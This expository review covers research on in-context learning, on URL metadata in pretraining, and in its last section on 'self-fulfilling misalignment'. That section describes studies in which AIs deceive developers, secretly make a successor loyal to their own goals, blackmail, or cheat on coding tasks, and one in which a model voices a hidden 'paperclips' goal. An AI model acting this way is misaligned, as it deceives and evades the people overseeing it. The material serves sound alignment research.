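In-context learning might not need repeated formats. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suggest in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that it comes from documents that stay on one subject. A short biography usually goes from a person's name to their nationality and then their occupation, so a model that recognizes a biography can better predict the next part. If its prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model can infer the hidden *concept* they share and complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

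If $\theta$ stands for a concept, the model's prediction is a weighted average over all the concepts it has learned:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\theta}p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$$

The paper uses an integral to allow for continuous concepts. Each example changes the weights on the concepts. "France: Paris" and "Peru: Lima" fit a list of capitals and a list of largest cities equally well, but "Australia: Canberra" fits only the capitals. If each example were three times as probable under one concept as under the other, four examples would turn even odds into 81 to 1.

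Unlike a biography, however, a prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that matches its training data perfectly will still reach the best possible answer as the number of examples grows. The main condition is that each example must provide more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps take away.

To test this, they generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Each concept was a *hidden Markov model*, a program that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each one. After training on this text, a 12-layer transformer (the type of network used in GPT-2 and most current language models) gave the right answer 81.2% of the time when the prompt contained 64 examples. In-context learning failed when the training text came from only one concept, when the transitions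 between its tokens were random, or when the prompts used concepts that weren't in the training text.

The last failure suggests that the model was choosing among rules it already knew. Choosing among known rules would be enough to complete the list of capitals, since a model trained on the web has already read plenty about capitals. None of the artificial documents was a list of examples, so the model didn't need to see the prompt's format in training. But a document from a single concept keeps repeating the same kinds of transition, and many of these would probably count as parallel structures by Chen and colleagues' definition, so the two explanations are closer than they first appear.

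### Rare items that appear in clusters

A rare surname may appear in only one news article in a large corpus, but ten times in that article. A model has little chance to memorize facts about the name, but it can use earlier mentions to better predict later ones. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, argue that in-context learning comes from training on data like this, which has a long tail of rare items and is *bursty*, meaning that an item's appearances cluster together.

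The researchers used images of handwritten characters instead of text. Each training sequence had eight characters, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth character for the model to label. A character's label stayed the same throughout training, so the model could either memorize it or look for it in the sequence. In the bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times. The researchers then tested the model on two characters it had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so it could learn the labels only from the examples in the sequence.

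The models learned to use the examples only if enough training sequences were bursty and there were many different characters. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 helped, as did giving each character several possible labels that changed between sequences. When all the characters were equally common, models that got better at using examples got worse at memorizing labels.

Language models can both memorize and learn from examples in the prompt, and Chan and colleagues suggest that this is because word frequencies vary so much. They made the characters' frequencies follow *Zipf's law*, where the item of rank $r$ appears with frequency proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ at 1, roughly its value in natural languages, the models memorized the common characters and could still learn new ones from examples. A more recent theoretical paper, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution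 Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), also finds a trade-off. Models trained on data with a heavier tail are better at selecting the right task but generalize less well when training data is limited.

Every sequence in Chan and colleagues' experiment had the same format, whether or not it was bursty, so a repeated format wasn't enough by itself. The earlier examples also had to help the model predict the later ones. The earlier lines in the list of capitals do this because every line follows the same rule. The experiment can't show whether a model would learn the same ability from ordinary prose, because the training sequences already looked like the test.

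These models could also learn pairings that were absent from training, which Xie and colleagues' model could not. The results for different model designs also conflict. Recurrent networks never learned from examples in Chan and colleagues' tests but did better than transformers in Xie and colleagues' tests. The two studies probably measured different abilities. Completing a list of capitals means selecting a known rule, while using arbitrary numbers as part-of-speech tags, as GPT-NeoX did, means learning new pairings from the prompt.

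### A model trained on no human text

*Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026), a preprint dated 6 October 2026, describes a model that is capable of in-context learning even though it never trained on a human document. The model has about 300 million weights, and every sequence in its training data came from a small random program. This is evidence that human formats are not necessary for in-context learning.

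Each program consists of 8 to 32 numbers between −1 and 1. At each step, a number changes according to the values of several others, by a randomly chosen equation with a little noise. Some numbers change only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which creates patterns over longer distances. The program then outputs one byte, based on whether each of the first eight numbers is above or below zero. The researchers used a new program for every sequence, so the model could improve its predictions only by working out how the current program behaved, not by memorizing earlier ones.

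They trained the model on 150 billion bytes, in sequences that grew from about a thousand bytes to about a million. Then they had it predict Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, without changing its weights. A uniform guess has a loss of 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of a language, the model's loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. The differences between languages don't mean much, because a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

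The scores show that the model adapts to real text, but much of this adaptation may be simple. On source code, the model reached 1.54 bits per byte. PPMd, a compression program that counts which bytes follow which, reached 1.82, and nobody would say that it had learned to follow examples. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that some researchers use "in-context learning" more broadly, for any improvement in prediction as the text gets longer. The Wikipedia scores measure only this broader kind.

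The model's results with numbers are better evidence that it can learn a task from examples. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave it lines such as "482,731=1", where the 1 means that the second number is larger, and asked it to complete a new line. After 8,192 examples, it was right 97% of the time when one number was twice the other, and 68% of the time when they differed by about a fifteenth. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. It could also judge whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third, with 62% to 93% accuracy. So it could infer a rule from lines in a repeated format, but it needed far more examples than language models usually get.

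Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model could not complete "Norway:" unless the text before it had already connected Norway with Oslo. They also say that, even after a million bytes, it predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models do.

Human text did influence the model's design, because the researchers chose the settings of their random programs by how well the trained model did on natural language. Each sequence also came from a single program, so its parts followed the same rules, which is close to what Chen and colleagues mean by a parallel structure. The result is therefore good evidence against the need for human formats, but not against the need for repeated structure of some kind.

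DNA contains repeated structure that nobody designed. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict DNA sequences, on 100 rules for transforming eight-bit strings, such as reversing them. They wrote the bits as random DNA letters for Evo2 and as random digits for the Qwen3 language models. Both kinds of model improved steadily each time the number of examples doubled. But with only one example, Evo2 did worse than always guessing the most common answer.

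Not all artificial data helps a model learn from its prompt. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) compares several sources on six tasks that a model has to learn this way. A self-play method, which produces richer data as training goes on, improved performance on all six. Sequences from random grammars helped a lot with recalling paired items, but only a little with the other tasks. Data from a "universal prior", roughly the output of random computer programs, hardly helped.

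Human formats may therefore be sufficient but not necessary for in-context learning. Still, changing the documents in a corpus can change how a model uses its prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 models on prompts where copying a nearby example gives one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gives another. About a third of the models tended to give the copied answer. Training on artificial documents that define word endings and then ask about them moved models towards combining information. Fine-tuning on similar exercises built from real documents made models more accurate when a prompt gives familiar labels new meanings, which GPT-NeoX handled badly in the case of shuffled tags.

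## Web addresses as labels for where a text comes from

A reader can often guess what kind of text a page contains from its web address, or URL. A page on en.wikipedia.org is probably an encyclopedia article, and a page on boards.4chan.org is probably a thread on an anonymous message board. The URL is therefore a document convention, but like the HTML title, it is missing from most models' training data. Although web corpora often record URLs, developers normally train only on the text.

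Addresses are convenient to study because they are already stored separately from the text, so researchers can add them to the documents and measure what changes. Translations are harder to study because researchers have to find them in a corpus before removing them, and they will miss some.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, were early to train a language model this way. CTRL has 1.63 billion weights and learned from 140 gigabytes of text. Each stretch of text began with a *control code* for its source, such as "Wikipedia", "Books" or "Reviews", and pages from OpenWebText also began with their addresses. If $c$ is the code, the model learns

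$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},c)$$

A user can then choose the code. Given the code "Horror" and the words "A knife", CTRL wrote about a scream and a spider. Given "Reviews" and the same words, it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well" and rated the knife 4.0. Users could also request a review with a particular rating, or invent a web address containing a date and a subject to get a matching article.

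CTRL's reviews put the score before the main text, so the model learns to write prose that fits the score, whereas in the kettle review the score came last and the model had to predict it from the prose. A researcher can also compare how probable a passage is after each code to estimate which part of the training data it most resembles.

### Training with addresses, then without them

CTRL's codes gave users more control over what the model wrote. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) examines whether labels also help a model learn, even if nobody supplies them after training. *Metadata* means information about a document, such as its web address, author or date.

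Their method, MeCo, puts a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document for the first 90% of training and omits it for the last 10%, which they call the cooldown. The model reads the address but is not trained to predict it, because early tests suggested that training on the address tokens slightly hurt performance. The address is therefore only a cue, unlike the "5/5" in the kettle review, which the model also has to predict.

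Gao and colleagues tested the models on ten sets of questions about knowledge, reasoning and common sense, with five worked examples in each prompt and no address. These are the average scores:

| Weights | Training tokens | Standard training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
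| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

A standard model with 1.6 billion weights needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the researchers say that MeCo saved 33% of the data. This saving is the one-point gain expressed in tokens, and it looks large because scores rise slowly at this stage of training. MeCo also raised the average by about a point on two other web corpora.

The 1.6-billion-weight MeCo model did worse than the standard model on three of the ten tests, and just over half of its average lead came from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where it led by 5.2 points. Some of that lead may be luck, because the standard model's OpenBookQA score fell from 50.2 after 48 billion tokens to 46.0 at the end of training.

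Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment. To estimate the effect of chance, they took the standard model at 90% of its training and finished it three times with different data. The average scores were between 55.5 and 55.7. This small spread is reassuring, but the three runs shared most of their training, so independent runs would probably vary more. The best evidence for MeCo is that it outperformed standard training at all four model sizes and on all three corpora.

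Without a cooldown, a model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3 when the prompt had no address, much worse than standard training. Mixing the 10% of unlabelled documents in throughout training gave an average of 56.4, nearly as good as putting them at the end.

Addresses still affected the model's performance after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable one for each test, such as "www.factquizmaster.com" for OpenBookQA, and adding these to the prompts raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2. The standard model gained only 0.1. The effect was larger without worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, the MeCo model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of a real trivia site, and 53.6 with 4chan's. As with "Français:" in PaLM's prompts, the right cue brought out an ability that the plain prompt did not.

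Addresses also affected the model's open-ended text. An automatic classifier rated that text less toxic when the prompt began with en.wikipedia.org. The address had a similar but weaker effect on the standard model, which had presumably learned something about it because ordinary web pages mention it often enough.

### Random strings in place of addresses

Gao and colleagues then replaced the site names with other labels and trained a new 1.6-billion-weight model with each:

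| Label before each document | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Site name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Ending of the site name | org | 56.2 |
| Random string for each site | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

The random strings worked as well as the real names. Gao and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the label is unnecessary, and that it is enough to signal which documents belong together. The result for "org" fits this, since that label puts a huge variety of sites in one group. So does the result for topics, which group documents by content instead of by site. (A language model wrote the topics after reading the start of each document, which took about as much computing time as the pretraining itself, so this isn't a practical method.)

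The experiment shows that the words in an address are unnecessary, but a random string may still acquire a meaning from the documents that follow it. If every Wikipedia article follows "7dsjuj3a-olp0", the model can learn that this string comes before sober, factual prose, just as it can for "en.wikipedia.org".

The words in an address should matter more when a user invents the address. A model can guess from the parts of "factquizmaster" that it suggests a quiz, but a new random string would give no such clue. Real names may therefore be no better than random strings for training, yet much better for controlling what the model writes.

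The role of grouping is also less certain than it appears from the table. In another test, Gao and colleagues kept only the most common 2% of addresses, which cover 65% of the documents, and replaced the others with "unknown". This lost some of the gain, so rare addresses seem to help. But a rare site's random string appears before at most a hundred or so documents, which gives the model little chance to learn what they have in common. It is therefore odd that random strings did no worse overall than real addresses. Some of these results may be noise, since they come from single runs and differ by only a few tenths of a point. A useful control would assign documents to groups at random. If those labels helped too, grouping by source would not be the explanation.

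Gao and colleagues suggest two ways grouping could help. The model might learn which sources are useful and give them more weight, or it might just form a better organized representation of the corpus, without learning which parts are good. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

### What a model has to infer without a label

An address can also make a model worse, because it removes the need to work out where a text came from. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, explain this with a formula much like the one for hidden concepts in the previous section. If $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is what comes next and $G$ is a possible source, then

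$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{G}p(y\mid x,G)\;p(G\mid x)$$

The first factor is the prediction for each source, and the second is how likely that source is, given the text so far. (The paper writes the sum as an integral.)

Suppose that half of a corpus comes from an encyclopedia and half from a joke site. After "Tim Cook is", the next word is "the" with a probability of 0.8 in the encyclopedia and 0.2 on the joke site. With no evidence about the source, the best prediction is

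$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$$

With a label that identifies the encyclopedia, it is 0.8. Without the label, but after a paragraph that favours the encyclopedia by 4 to 1, it is

$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$$

The model has to recognize encyclopedic prose to get from 0.5 to 0.68. Training without labels rewards it for learning to do so, but training with labels doesn't, because the label lets the model predict 0.8 whatever the prose is like. If it is then given text without labels, it may stay near 0.5 even when the source is fairly obvious. This would explain why Gao and colleagues' model did so badly when it had trained only on text with addresses.

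Labelled documents teach a model more efficiently what text from each source is like, because the model doesn't have to infer the source first. Labels should therefore help if the prompt makes the source easy to recognize, and hurt if it doesn't.

To test this, Higuchi and colleagues generated text from artificial grammars, so they knew the exact source of every sequence. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. In each of five steps, a program replaces every symbol with two or three others, using one of two sets of rules. Five choices between two sets give 32 possible grammars, and the label lists some or all of the choices. Half of the training sequences had labels. The other half, and all the sequences in the tests below, had blank tokens in the same positions.

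The researchers gave each model the beginning of a sequence and checked whether its completed sequence was grammatical, meaning that one of the grammars could have produced it. The table shows the percentage that were:

| Choices in the training labels | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
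| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| All five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

With five-token prompts, the models trained on detailed labels almost always failed. Probes of their internal activations after these prompts also recovered the grammar no better than chance, while probes of the model trained without labels did better. Most of this gap disappeared with prompts of 50 or 100 tokens.

For long prompts, labels with one or three choices gave a modest benefit, raising accuracy by up to 7 points. Complete labels were never clearly better than no labels, so the trade-off looks good only for partial labels.

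One result doesn't fit the explanation well. When predicting one token at a time without labels, all the models had almost exactly the same average penalty. Even at position 5, it was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and 0.8866 for the one trained with complete labels. If the second model could not tell which grammar it was seeing, its predictions there should have been worse. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that it compensated by predicting better within each grammar, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for the two effects to cancel so precisely at every position they measured.

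### Addresses, quality scores and topics on real pages

On web text, the disadvantage for short prompts seems much milder. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Throughout training, they put the full address before 90% of the sequences and left the rest unlabelled. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 on nine tests, compared with 46.7 for standard training, and it matched the standard model after only 60 billion tokens. With no examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7.

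Addresses helped with long prompts and made little difference with short ones, which is roughly what Higuchi and colleagues' account predicts. But the five worked examples in the long prompts also show the model what the task is, so the test doesn't separate the effect of a longer prompt from the effect of examples.

Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's schedule, which puts the unlabelled documents at the end, and found no gain over standard training. They suggest that differences in data, models or testing software may explain the conflicting results. Both groups found that addresses help, but they disagree about whether to mix in the unlabelled documents or save them for last.

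Two other kinds of label did not speed up training: a score for educational quality, rounded to a whole number, and one of 576 combinations of topic and format. Both helped somewhat when the researchers supplied a suitable label at test time. The topic and format labels raised the average from 46.7 to 47.5.

A user can also exaggerate a label's effect. If $p_0$ is the model's prediction without the label and $p_c$ is its prediction with it, the exaggerated prediction is proportional to

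$$p_0\left(\frac{p_c}{p_0}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is the ordinary labelled prediction, and larger values push the text further towards the label. In the Tim Cook example, the label raises the probability of "the" from 0.5 to 0.8. With $\gamma=1.5$, the value Fan and colleagues mostly used, the probability would rise to about 0.89 if only one other word were possible. They conclude that topic and format labels are good for steering a model's text, even though they don't make the model learn faster.

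The problem with those labels may have been that they were too coarse. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, repeated the experiment with finer ones. They multiplied the raw quality score by ten before rounding it, and had a language model describe each document's topic and format in its own words. They also tried putting labels after the documents:

| Label | Label before the text | Label after the text |
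|---|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, 3 levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, finer scale | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Standard training again scored 46.7. Among labels placed before the text, only the finer ones helped. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that "org" is less useful than the full site name.

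A label after the text works like the rating in the kettle review, because the model has to predict it. This placement helped with some labels, but generally less than putting the label first. A model trained to predict finer quality scores did so very accurately, but it did worse on the tests than a model that had to predict only three levels. The researchers suspect that it specialized too much in judging quality. Probes also identified a document's topic less accurately from that model's internal numbers, which supports this explanation.

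The quality scores and topics came from other models, so they are not document conventions, but they help show what an address contributes. The site name gives some information about quality and format, while the rest of the address often describes the subject. Training with only the site name scored 47.2 and training with only the rest scored 46.9, both worse than training with the whole address.

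Full addresses also made the training text easier to predict, but this is poor evidence that the model learned more from it. The later part of an address often contains words from the page, as a title does, and the model can copy them. The model also directed much of its *attention*, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, to the opening "https", but training with "https" alone gave no benefit, so high attention to part of an address doesn't show that the part helps training.

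Another control weakens the grouping explanation. Fan and colleagues put the same five invented tokens in front of most sequences, so the tokens carried no information about the source. The model still averaged 47.1. An empty pair of markers gave only 46.7, so marking where a sequence starts was not enough. In the last layer, attention to the five tokens varied with a document's quality, and the researchers think the model had used them to sort documents on its own. If so, perhaps two-fifths of the benefit of an address is available without any label.

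These differences are small, and the comparison is slightly unequal. The scores above 46.7 are averages of three runs, while the score for standard training seems to come from a single run, since its results match the earlier paper's on every test.

### Sources marked as reliable

Whether a model learns which sources to give more weight is harder to test, because a model can imitate a source's style without accepting its claims. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) used made-up names for famous people to separate imitating the style from accepting the claims.

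They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions and questions. A definition had three parts: a random string that served as a tag, an alias, and a real name. In this invented example, "qwerty" is the tag:

```
qwerty xyz Cleopatra
Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen
```

The two lines were separate documents, so the model could connect them only through its weights. One tag was reliable, meaning that the answers about an alias always fitted the person in its definition, while with the other tag they never did.

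In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases. A third of these had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one, and a third had a tag the model had never seen. This stage included no questions, and all the definitions were true. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately about those with the reliable tag than about those with the unreliable one, although nothing in the second stage had rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked for the person's name.

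The tags were random strings, like those that replaced addresses, so the model must have learned their significance from the first stage. This shows how such a label could come to affect what a model learns from a document, as well as how it predicts the document will look.

In another version, the tags were right only some of the time. When they were right half the time, they had no effect, and a definition's influence on the model depended on whether it fitted the answers. At 95%, its influence depended more on the tag than on that fit, so a false definition with the reliable tag had more influence than a true one with the unreliable tag. If the same thing happens with web addresses, the occasional errors on a usually accurate site could have an unusually strong influence on a model.

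Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why this happens. One possibility is that a definition and the questions about the same alias have similar *gradients*, meaning that training on either would change the weights in similar directions. Learning the definition would then also improve the answers. The researchers found that these gradients were more alike for new definitions with the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on those definitions. The effect was also weaker when each training step averaged over more documents, which fits one theory of why gradients become similar. But averaging over more documents also made the models worse at the whole task, so that evidence is ambiguous.

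It is also unclear whether the model learned to rely on one tag or to disregard the other. When the researchers asked the model for the names behind the aliases, it did better on aliases with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this. When they combined the two training stages into one, the model did better on aliases with the reliable tag, as expected.

The experiment is far from ordinary pretraining. The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights, and it depended on the person's name coming last in the definition. In the main test, each tag was either always reliable or always unreliable, unlike real websites. A more realistic test would train models from scratch on text labeled with web addresses, put the same false claims under Wikipedia's address for one model and 4chan's for another, and ask about those claims without giving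 an address. Neither Krasheninnikov and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues ran this test, so the idea that MeCo works by teaching models which sites to believe remains a guess.

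## What documents say about AI systems

Developers usually run a chat model on a transcript that opens with an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant". The model has already trained on many documents about AI, including news reports, research papers and novels in which a ship's computer attacks the crew. If these documents often describe AI systems as deceitful, the model may be more likely to continue the transcript with deceitful replies.

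Descriptions of AI systems stretch the idea of a document convention. The web addresses in the previous section had a fixed form, and researchers added them on purpose. Here the label is only the name of a role, and its content is ordinary prose about what some AI did. The writers were describing other systems or imaginary ones, usually before the model existed, so the prose isn't a record of the model's own behaviour. But the role name could still act as a cue, with the descriptions linking situations to what an AI does in them.

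An AI system is *misaligned* if it acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. *Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the hypothesis that training on text about misaligned AI makes models more misaligned. Alex Turner discussed it in a 2025 essay.

Descriptions of a named AI system can affect how a model behaves under that name. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote German, although it had not trained on any examples of Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about hiding its "secret goal", and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. They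 find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal, though the prompt itself strongly suggested a villainous character.

### Training on good and bad examples

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents. Each model cost about $35,000, so they could afford only one run per condition.

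The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question puts an AI in a situation and offers it two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents were news stories, research papers, lectures and film plots. The researchers made no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions.

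The researchers added the good documents to one model's training text and the bad documents to another's, where they made up about 1% of the tokens. They trained a third model on the ordinary text. For a fourth, they removed the documents that a keyword filter flagged as related to AI, which made up 9.3% of the web text, and replaced them with repeats of other documents.

The misalignment rate is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the bad action. The researchers described the model as an AI in the prompts and averaged the results over four wordings and both orders of the answers.

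| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| AI documents filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Bad examples at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 47.5 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 |
| Good examples at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 |

For the "at the end" rows, the researchers gave the ordinary model another billion tokens of training, half of them from the added documents. These models therefore saw about a tenth as many examples as the "throughout" models, but their scores changed more. Qorib and colleagues similarly found that translations usually helped most at the end of training.

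Good examples throughout training lowered the misalignment rate on the article questions from 45% to 9%. Bad examples throughout training raised it by only 6 points, and did not raise it on the textbook questions. The model trained on bad examples became less misaligned early in the second stage of training, though the share of bad examples stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

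### The filtered and unfiltered baselines

The ordinary model seems to have had little preference between the actions. It scored 45%, and a model that always answered "A" would score 50%, because the researchers reversed the answers half the time. The ordinary model also had the strongest bias towards one position. Its score therefore does not mean that it had learned to predict bad conduct from an AI.

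The filtered model preferred the good action more clearly. Tice and colleagues conclude that ordinary discussion of AI makes models more misaligned, but the filter removed too broad a range of text to show which documents were responsible. They designed it to miss as little as possible, so it removed any document containing a term such as "transformer" or "OpenAI", and any that mentioned a robot along with a word such as "dangerous". It also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, and a good deal of text about science and software. One removed document is a news report about a public discussion of military ethics, illustrated with a robot that finds land mines.

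Something in that 9% of the text probably raised the misalignment rate, but it may not have been the hostile portrayals of AI. One useful control would remove only those portrayals, and another would remove the same amount of unrelated text.

Removing the AI documents also had a much smaller effect than adding good examples. With both changes, the rate on the article questions was 4%.

### How closely the questions resemble the documents

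The researchers made the documents from the article questions, so a model could do well on those questions by recalling how similar stories ended. The textbook questions are a better test. Good examples lowered the rate on them from 40% to 6%, so the model must have learned something that carried over to new situations.

The new situations weren't very different, however. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about many of the same dangers. In the examples that Tice and colleagues print, the bad option often has a justification beginning with "since", while the good one often has a drawback introduced by "even though" or "even if". The added documents also explain why the AI avoided the other action. A model could have learned to recognize this contrast without its conduct changing much more broadly.

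GPT-5.2 picked the bad action less than 1% of the time when the prompt described it as helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. Tice and colleagues take this as validation of the questions. The result shows that the questions are clear, but also that a model can answer nearly all of them using only the distinction between an aligned and a misaligned AI.

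Their other tests suggest that the effect was fairly narrow. Good examples lowered the models' scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but made little difference to five broad personality traits such as openness. They also didn't consistently protect the models against later fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. After that fine-tuning, all four main models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

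### Whether the name "AI" matters

If $s$ is a situation, $r$ is the role named in the prompt and $a$ is an action, the questions measure

$$p(a\mid s,r)$$

with $r$ set to "AI". If the documents had attached conduct to that name, changing the name should change the answer. If they had taught good conduct in general, it should make little difference.

Tice and colleagues came closest to testing this with stories about a virtuous character known only as a "special token". When prompted with "You are a special token", a model trained on these stories was less misaligned than the ordinary model. They consider this some evidence that conduct can attach to other names. But they had also filtered documents about AI out of this model's training text, which lowers the rate of misalignment by itself, so the stories may have contributed little.

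Another set of stories used the right name but different situations. These were old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They worked much less well than the documents based on the questions, although they contained more tokens than the good examples used at the same stage. Linking the name to decent behaviour was evidently not enough. Tice and colleagues point out that most of the text in novels is plot and scenery, and that a small model may struggle to apply a lesson from everyday scenes to high-stakes ones.

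Some of the best evidence about the name comes from tests after *post-training*, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The researchers asked the questions with and without the line "You are an AI assistant." Adding it raised the ordinary model's rate from 34.9% to 41.0% on the article questions and from 29.2% to 38.8% on the textbook questions. The filtered model's rates rose by only about one point. We would expect this difference if the ordinary model had picked up an unfavourable association with the name from its training text.

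However, the line had almost no effect on the model trained on bad examples throughout, even though its training data contained the most text about misbehaving AI. Many of the questions are also obviously addressed to an AI, so leaving out the line doesn't remove the cue. A cleaner experiment would be to train one model on the good examples and another on copies in which a human employee does the same things, then question both as AIs.

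### What remained after post-training

Post-training consisted of about 2.2 million example conversations, followed by roughly 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Most of the benefit of the good examples remained afterward. With a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these examples throughout chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Further training on code and multiple-choice questions barely changed these rates.

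The bad examples are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. After post-training, the model that had read them throughout was less misaligned than the ordinary one (27% versus 41%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Only bad examples added late in training left a model worse than the ordinary one.

The post-training was also not designed to prevent the misconduct in the questions. Its safety examples were mostly about users asking for harmful content, rather than an AI deceiving its developers. OLMo-2 7B, an outside model of about the same size that was not trained on the added documents, scored 8% with the same helpful, honest and harmless prompt. Pretraining on good examples is therefore not the only way to get a low score.

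Training on good examples may have reduced the models' ordinary ability. Across seven tests, the average score after post-training fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they came late. With the documents throughout training, scores dropped 11 points each on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, and PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. The model scored 55% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on good examples and filtered text lost almost nothing on either test but did 11 points worse on arithmetic problems. Each model was trained only once, so it is hard to know how much of this the documents caused.

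### Tests that look less like the documents

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, doubted the hypothesis before these results appeared. In an undated post, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it argues that post-training influences a model's behavior far more than web text does. It accepts that documents about AI can have such effects, but only if they are very prominent and little later training counteracts them. Tice and colleagues' documents were prominent, with thousands written around each article question.

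The most serious objection comes from an attempt to reproduce the effect in a stronger model. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI describes training one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of the good documents, a second on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. OpenAI then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

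The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, though their scores were closer together. That order did not hold on other tests. The models with good and bad examples scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. On the other two, the model with good examples did better on a test of blackmail, and the one with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, with opportunities to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

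Both good and bad examples of AI behavior left the model at least as well aligned as no examples on every chat test. This is a problem for the idea that the documents work as labels, because if the models had learned from them how an AI acts, good and bad examples should have had opposite effects. OpenAI suggests that any document about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, whichever action the AI in the document takes. OpenAI also cautions that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that other kinds of documents might work better, and that the effects might last longer if the documents were inserted earlier.

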